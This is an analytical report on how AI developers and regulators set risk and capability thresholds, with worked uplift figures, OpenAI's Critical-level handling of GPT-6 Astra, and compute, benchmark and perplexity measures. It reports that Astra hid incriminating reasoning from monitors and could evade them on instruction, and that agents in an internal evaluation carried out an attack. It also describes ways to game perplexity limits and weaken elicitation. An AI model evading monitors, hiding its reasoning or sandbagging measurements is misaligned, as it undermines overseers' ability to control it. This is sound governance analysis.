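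A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because harm is what people want to avoid, and a model's capability is only one cause of it. Harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how strong society's defences are. Risk thresholds also let companies compare dangers. A company that sets its biology and hacking limits separately might accept a hundred times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing. And if a company sets an acceptable level of risk before it pays for a model, it will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

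But risk is very hard to estimate. Testers can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, whereas nobody can run a year of world history with the model and again without it. Aviation regulators have decades of failure records, and AI has no comparable history of catastrophes. A company could also bring an inconvenient estimate under the limit by changing a few assumptions. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them, in three steps:

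1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Model the routes from a capability to the harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 200 groups attempt a biological attack each year, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. On average, one attack succeeds every five years, and the expected toll is 200 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 2,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that society will tolerate at most 100 more expected deaths a year because of AI, the equivalent of one extra successful attack per century.

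If a model multiplies each group's chance of success by *u*, it adds 2,000 × (*u* − 1) expected deaths. The highest acceptable *u* is therefore 1.05, so a model that raised attackers' chances by more than 5% would be over the limit unless its safeguards reduced the effect.

The best available evidence is far less precise than that. The laboratory trial described earlier estimated that AI multiplied beginners' success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If those figures applied to a whole attack, they would give the following results.

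| Uplift | Additional expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end of the interval) | −520 |
| 1.05 (the limit) | +100 |
| 1.4 (the estimate) | +800 |
| 2.62 (upper end of the interval) | +3,240 |

The estimate is eight times the tolerated increase, but the same data are compatible with AI preventing 520 deaths. More testing would not easily settle the matter, because precision grows only with the square root of the number of participants. A trial that could reliably tell an uplift of 1.05 from no uplift would need about 26,000 people, roughly 170 times as many as this one.

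The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. This evidence allows a developer to proceed if the rule is that it may do so until someone shows that its model exceeds the limit, but not if the developer must first show that the model is below the limit. A rough calculation from the interval gives about an 80% chance that the true uplift on these tasks was above 1.05, so a model can be more likely than not to exceed the limit even when a trial finds no statistically significant effect.

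However, AI's effect on a whole attack could be much smaller or much larger than its effect on a laboratory task. It could be smaller because a group that cannot obtain the materials gains nothing from better laboratory advice. It could be larger because gains on separate tasks multiply. If an attack required five tasks and AI independently multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall chance would rise 5.4-fold. AI might also lead more groups to try, or make each attack deadlier, and laboratory trials don't measure these effects.

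The assumptions about attackers matter just as much. With 20 groups instead of 200, the expected toll without AI would be 200 deaths, and the acceptable uplift would rise from 1.05 to 1.5. The same model, with an uplift of 1.4, would then be within the limit.

Safeguards can also bring a capable model within the limit. Suppose there are 200 groups again, but safeguards stop nine in ten of them from using the model. The average uplift falls from 1.4 to 1.04, and the model adds 80 expected deaths instead of 800. This is why capability thresholds usually trigger a requirement to add safeguards rather than an outright ban on the model.

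The figure of 100 tolerated deaths is a value judgement. Whoever sets it must decide how to weigh the harm against benefits such as faster vaccine research, how much money and delay a further reduction in risk is worth, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make these choices.

### Safety margins

A model's capabilities can grow between tests, and a test can miss some of what the model can do, so a developer needs to act before test results reach the limit. How much earlier depends partly on how fast the capability is growing. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.56, in three months. A developer that tested every three months would have to act once the measured task length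 reached 64% of the limit. If it then needed another three months to build safeguards, it would have to start at 41%. If attackers could also get the model to complete tasks one and a half times as long as the testers could, it would have to start at just over a quarter of the limit.

This calculation optimistically assumes steady progress. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardened network, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, succeeded in every completed run. A developer that waited for a result halfway to the limit might never have seen one.

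The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI tests every covered model before release, and can choose to test an unfinished version if it expects severe risk during development. Tests before release alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents responsible were taking part in an internal evaluation.

Developers can also leave a margin in how they score a test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge. A score of 80%, the experts' consensus result, is a sign that a model may have reached the "High" level. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. With refusals scored this way, Astra passed the mark on three of four such tests. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, though it suspects that two of the tests have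 become too easy to be useful.

A stronger precaution is to act as soon as the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. False alarms still do harm, since they delay useful research and can keep security tools from the people who defend hospitals and banks.

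### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI used this kind of trigger in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- Find flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working "zero-day" attacks on them, meaning attacks that exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, without human intervention.
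- Devise and carry out a novel cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

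On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the previous night. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent.

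By then OpenAI was already responding to the Hugging Face attack. It had paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

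OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It had also taken full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so the finding also required judgement, and OpenAI erred on the side of caution.

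OpenAI's response is harder to assess. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter rules, which complies only if those rules count as the required safeguards and controls. Outsiders had little to check them against, because the framework describes security controls for High models in detail but none for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the revision was still in progress on 18 August.

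OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model, although other filters might have caught them. Monitoring is in one respect a weaker safeguard for Astra than for Sol, because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

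OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra because it might be Critical, so the threshold clearly affected what the company did. But nobody can tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed the company down, because the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier. OpenAI has continued to hold models back since. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that every model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

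### How companies draw different lines

AI companies seldom state in their published safety frameworks how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning.

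These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. Some companies have since revised their frameworks. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

Recent policies from OpenAI and Anthropic show how much the lines can differ even when both companies worry about the same capability.

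| Capability | OpenAI's line | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|
| Helping beginners with known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools of 2021 | CB-1: significant help for such people to make or obtain, and use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage |
| Helping experts with novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
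| Speeding up AI research | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | A doubling of the pace of progress is an important yardstick |

A model might enable a trained virologist to develop a dangerous new pathogen but leave several of the hardest steps to human specialists. OpenAI would have to halt further development of such a model, which would cross its Critical line, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The same model would fall short of Anthropic's CB-2 line because it could not replace those specialists throughout the project.

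Anthropic sets the lower threshold for AI research, so neither company is stricter in every area. OpenAI's example of its Critical level is an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to o3 arriving in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A model that cut this to ten weeks would match Anthropic's yardstick but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level.

Companies also differ in what they commit to do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework still contains the instruction to halt, while Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause in February 2026. Most of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, so companies could all lower their standards together. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if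 a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

### The objection that companies write their own limits

A company that writes its own threshold can choose vague words, decide what they mean when a model approaches the threshold, and revise them if they become inconvenient. One example is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required against a model acting harmfully on its own.

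OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High hacking skill with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The framework mentions the condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, which favours the Midas Project's reading. But the framework also allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously.

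The dispute matters legally because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make promises that are hard to break. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the 2025 version is not much of a commitment because it generally does not state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

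Even a fairly concrete threshold can be hard to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra below this level and, within days, announced that it had built an automated research intern. Both statements may be true, because an intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, but the framework includes no test score that distinguishes the two roles.

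Companies have reasons to keep some discretion over their thresholds. A fixed score can become meaningless when a test leaks or proves too easy, as OpenAI suspects of its biology tests, and new evidence may show that a threshold was set in the wrong place. But a company can revise its thresholds openly, recording each change and the reason for it. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a record, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise. They also want companies to pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards it triggers, and to pause if they cannot meet that standard.

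Raman and colleagues at Berkeley would leave less of the decision to the company. They recommend setting thresholds for intolerable risk through deliberation among many parties, with a margin for error, and measuring a model's effect against a suitable baseline. They also want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, which would settle who bears the burden of proof, a question the worked example left open. OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. On 30 November 2026 it proposed that the industry adopt common limits and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

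Governments could set the tolerated level of harm without knowing how any particular model works. Turning that level into a capability threshold is harder, because it requires test results that companies hold and assumptions about attackers that nobody can verify. In the worked example, changing the number of groups from 200 to 20 moved the acceptable uplift from 1.05 to 1.5. If a company could choose the number of groups in private, it would be setting its own limit even if a government had chosen the number of deaths.

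## Measures that rival developers could share: compute, benchmarks and perplexity

Rival companies can keep to a common limit only if they can all report the same number and compare it. A good shared measure would meet five requirements:

- It tracks danger, so that models over the limit really are the ones that could do more harm.
- It means the same thing at every company.
- A company cannot easily change its score without changing what the model can do.
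- Developers can learn or forecast it before they finish the model, since agents can do damage inside a company before any release.
- Publishing it gives away little about how the company builds its models.

The third requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Companies usually want their models to score well, so test designers have learned to guard against exaggeration. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look weaker than it is, and few existing measures have had to withstand that.

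### Training compute

Lawmakers have so far relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (In some models only part of the parameters work on each token, and developers count only that part.)

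This model would be above the European Union's compute threshold and below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer can contest this. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Legislators used compute as a proxy because bigger training runs have usually produced more capable models, but neither threshold corresponds to a particular danger.

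Heim and Koessler defended this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can calculate compute before training starts, the calculation costs almost nothing, and outsiders can check it against the chips a company uses. They recommended compute as a first filter to pick out models that need closer study, but thought it too crude for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because smaller models with better training often outperform larger ones.

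Hooker's worry about fixed compute thresholds has proved justified. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is a ninth of California's threshold and barely above Europe's. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the capability will need only about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company could build an equally capable model without reaching either threshold.

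Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models as companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. It also considers a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to inspect, but it cannot serve as a limit because it rises whenever the leading company does a larger training run.

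Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when someone runs it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they can write more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, observed that in 2024 AI companies shifted their focus from scaling up the compute for training models to scaling up the compute for running them. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, first estimated that OpenAI's o3 cost about $20 per puzzle on its low setting and $3,000 on its high one. They later raised the low estimate to $200, and Ord presumed that the high one had also risen tenfold. Either way, the high setting cost about 150 times as much as the low one with the same trained model, and none of that difference counts as training compute.

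A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers, which engineers call distillation. Training the small model may take little compute, even though it depends on the large model. Accounting rules can require companies to add the compute used to train both models, but the rules must also specify how much of the large model's training to count.

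### Benchmarks and domain tests

The most direct measure is a test of the dangerous ability itself. When a model takes over AISI's hardened network, evaluators have seen it attack a network and don't need to infer that ability from another number. But models soon pass such tests, and evaluators cannot use a test that every new model passes to distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one.

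FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark can become nearly useless. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, up from a previous record of 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By September, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected errors in the problems in June, so the September score comes from a slightly different set.

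If companies had agreed in July 2025 to stop at 50%, they would have needed a new test and a new agreement about a year later. Tests of dangerous abilities don't last any longer. Two models have already solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network.

Companies can give the same test and still get results that are hard to compare. GPT-5.2 Pro, which spends more computing power on each answer, scored 31%, while the standard GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its highest setting. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticises tables of benchmark scores for ignoring how long a model may think. A shared limit would have to fix the computing budget and the tools a model can use. It would also need to guard against weak elicitation, because a company that wanted a low score could put little effort into drawing out the model's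 abilities.

Domain tests also give results late, because most require a model that has finished much of its training. Scores can jump with little warning, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on Zero Energy. Sharing scores protects trade secrets well, though, since a score reveals almost nothing about how the company trained the model.

### What perplexity measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers can take much earlier. Perplexity describes how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. The tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

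*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports *L*, which it calls log-perplexity. The unit is the nat, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

Pachocki links OpenAI's scores to the abilities that appeared at each level. The two middle columns convert his figures.

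| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
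| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The differences look small but add up over a long text. A model at 0.76 assigns a 100-token passage about 3.3 million times (*e*¹⁵) the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities, and that prompting and later training mainly bring them out. OpenAI has used perplexity to track pretraining for years, while capability tests have come into use and then been abandoned. He therefore expects perplexity to stay informative as those tests become obsolete.

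Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI much better. One such improvement would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This is urgent because AI might start to improve pretraining. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

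OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) welcomed them as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining is still progressing. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has already helped design the newest models.

The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI issued a broader statement eight days later, on 30 November.

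Perplexity's greatest advantage is that developers can forecast it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Companies could therefore agree not to start a run that they expected to take perplexity below the limit, and could check perplexity during training.

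They cannot forecast the model's abilities in the same way. Pachocki accepts that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would therefore have a different basis from the thresholds for biology and hacking, which start from a particular harm. The case for such a limit is that the last few steps brought abilities people were not ready for, and the next one might too.

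thezvi questions how much of the jump in mathematics perplexity really explains, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. One company's series of models cannot separate these causes.

Pachocki names four weaknesses himself:

- Developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
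- It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves the perplexity of the base model unchanged.
- Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

The size of an improvement is hard to judge because the floor, the score a perfect predictor would get, is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 0.06 of the remaining 0.16, or 38% of its avoidable error. If the floor were 0.30, the same improvement would remove only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit that seemed only slightly too loose could allow a large leap.

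### Why raw scores are not comparable

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens, and each company can design its own. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each one contains more text, so a model that uses them gets a worse score per token even if it predicts the text equally well.

Suppose company A's tokens average 4 bytes, the units in which computers store text, and its model scores 0.80 nats per token. Dividing by 4 and by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives 0.289 bits per byte. If company B's tokens average 5 bytes, a model of the same quality would also score 0.289 bits per byte, but its score per token would be 0.289 × 5 × 0.693 = 1.00 nats. On OpenAI's scale, B's model would look about as weak as GPT-3.5, and a rule against models scoring below 0.90 nats per token would stop A but not B.

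Microsoft has already published one score comparable with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, roughly the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi quotes him explaining that Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested bits per byte, with different test sets, for comparisons across the industry.

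The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Ord objects that newer models' training focuses more on code, so a falling score on code may exaggerate their general improvement. Pachocki concedes a version of this point for older models, as he considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on.

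*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's analysis of 19 open-weight reasoning models, provides the best evidence on this objection. He tested their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the scores for differences between tokenisers. Scores on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which text he used. This makes Ord's concern less serious for a broad test set. It is weaker support for OpenAI's chart, which used only one company's code, because Ivanov found weaker correlations between some individual datasets.

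Ivanov's method could also be the basis for an industry standard that scores models on fresh text of several kinds, in units that don't depend on the tokeniser. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily. The third party would have to replace the text regularly, before companies could train on it.

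Perplexity reveals more to competitors than a test score does, because it shows how quickly a company's pretraining research is advancing. Companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and Pachocki admits that publishing them gives rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But a perplexity figure does not reveal the methods behind it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argues that the figures cannot be so commercially sensitive if OpenAI chose to publish them, and he wants Anthropic to publish its own. thezvi agrees that Anthropic should, but notes that securities law may make this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

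### How a company could get round a perplexity limit

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a deliberately silly example of cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. Because −ln 0 is infinite, so is its perplexity, yet the model could be extremely capable.

A less obvious trick would be to multiply every probability the model gives to ordinary tokens by 0.905 and assign the rest to a meaningless token. This would add 0.10 to the log-perplexity, raising a forbidden 0.70 to a permitted 0.80, and the developer could undo it with one line of code. An auditor with access to the model could easily find this, but a company might use subtler tricks, such as adding training data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to reverse. A company might also, without meaning to cheat, train its model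 to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, and it may then be unclear what the model's perplexity means. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would need to read the training code, inspect the data and sometimes train the model further to bring out hidden ability.

A limit could also lead companies to accumulate methods they are not yet allowed to use. If pretraining efficiency kept tripling every year during an 18-month limit, companies would have an unused gain of about 5.2-fold, all of which they could apply in a single training run once the limit lifted. A thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could do so sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI down stores up some progress like this, and that the delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare.

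### What a limit would have done since GPT-4

An industry-wide perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made by December 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had similar pretraining scores, as thezvi points out. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 153.8, mostly because OpenAI trained its base models further and taught them to reason.

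This comparison may understate how much pretraining improved. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between the two models, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens contained 5% more text on average, a base model that still scored 0.91 per token would be predicting about 5% better per byte. But an error of this size would not explain 28 points.

Ivanov made a more systematic estimate by fitting a line that predicts a model's index score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace continued without any improvement in perplexity. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

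The real effect could be smaller than Ivanov's figure, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more people and computing power into everything else. It could also be larger. Developers of open-weight models can learn from the answers of closed models, so some of their progress at a fixed perplexity may depend on better pretraining of those closed models, which an industry-wide limit would also stop.

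OpenAI's recent models suggest that pretraining still matters a great deal. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the index scores of its models rose by about 10 points a year. After pretraining began to improve again, Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of nearly 18 points a year since GPT-5.2. Other methods also improved in those nine months, so the faster rise may not be due to pretraining.

A perplexity limit would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. This might give safety researchers more time, but it would not be enough to prevent a particular dangerous ability, least of all automated AI research. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that a company could build a superhuman AI researcher from existing base models through later training alone, and that this researcher could most likely go on to build more capable AI despite the limit. They still support the proposal,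 provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add further restrictions once a standard existed.

### Would a combined measure do better?

The three measures fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use them together.

| Requirement | Training compute | Domain tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks danger | Weakly, and less well as efficiency improves | Most directly, until models pass the test | Partly, but misses later training and reasoning |
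| Comparable | Yes, with common accounting rules | Only with the same tools and budget | Only with shared text and bits per byte |
| Hard to game | Companies can distil larger models | Weak elicitation lowers the score | Altered predictions or data worsen the score |
| Available early | Before training starts | Mostly after training | By forecast before training, then by measurement during it |
| Reveals few secrets | Reveals the rough size of the run | Reveals little about methods | Reveals the pace of pretraining research |

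Developers could average these measures into a single score. This would be simple to publish, but a model with an alarming hacking result could stay under the limit because its other scores were low. It would be safer to give each measure its own limit and act when a model crosses any of them. For example, a limit of 140 on Epoch's index would have stopped OpenAI before GPT-5.2, even though perplexity had hardly moved.

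Flagging a model when any one of the three measures does would cause more false alarms than using a single measure, but it would miss fewer dangerous models. If each measure wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). If each measure missed 30% of dangerous models, again independently, all three would miss only 2.7% (0.3³). That figure is optimistic because the measures share some blind spots. For instance, none of them would detect a new tool that a user attaches to a model after its release.

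Companies could make false alarms less disruptive by attaching a different consequence to each measure. A developer that used a lot of training compute could have to report its scores. One that forecast very low perplexity could have to wait before starting the run, and one whose model did well on a hacking or biology test could have to add safeguards before anyone used the model. This would give compute the modest role that Heim and Koessler recommended and use perplexity before the model exists, when it has a clear advantage. Pachocki's proposal allows for this, since he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Companies would still have to agree on the other measurements, and replace any tests among them every year or so as models began to pass them.

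## Should rules attach to the capability, the developer or the use?

Even with a good way to measure danger, lawmakers would still have to decide whom a limit applies to. They can attach duties to what a model can do (capability-based regulation), to the organisation that develops it (entity-based regulation) or to what people do with it (use-based regulation).

Suppose a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research builds a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. A bank uses the model to help decide who gets a loan, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital.

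| Target | What triggers the rule | What it might require here | If a small company had built the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into well-defended networks | The developer must protect the model's files and block its hacking abilities for most customers | The small company would have the same duties |
| Developer | The company spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research | The company must vet its staff, guard its research secrets and report regularly on all its models | The small company would have no duties |
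| Use | Somebody uses the model for a regulated or forbidden purpose | The bank must check its decisions for discrimination, and the criminal has committed an offence | Nothing would change for the bank or the criminal |

A law's trigger, the condition that makes it apply, can differ from what the law regulates. For example, a law could apply to any company that has trained one very large model and regulate how that company vets its staff. Many laws use training compute as a trigger, but compute is only a proxy for capability, and it gets less accurate each year as training becomes more efficient.

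### The case for capability

The argument for attaching rules to capability runs as follows:

1. The harm a system can do depends on what it is able to do, whoever built it.
2. Capabilities that only the leading developers have today soon spread to others.
3. A rule that covers only named or large developers will therefore leave the same danger outside it before long.

The claim that harm depends on capability is strongest for misuse. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital gains as much from a start-up's model as from Google's, if both can do the work and neither refuses. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary to prevent misuse. The claim is weaker for accidents, which also depend on how many people rely on a model and how well its developer looks after it.

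There is good evidence that capabilities spread quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks. In simulated network attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. By October, the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

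The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it is almost twice what public benchmarks show. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. But even if the lag were twice what AISI measured, a hacking ability that only the leading companies have today would be free to download in eight to fourteen months.

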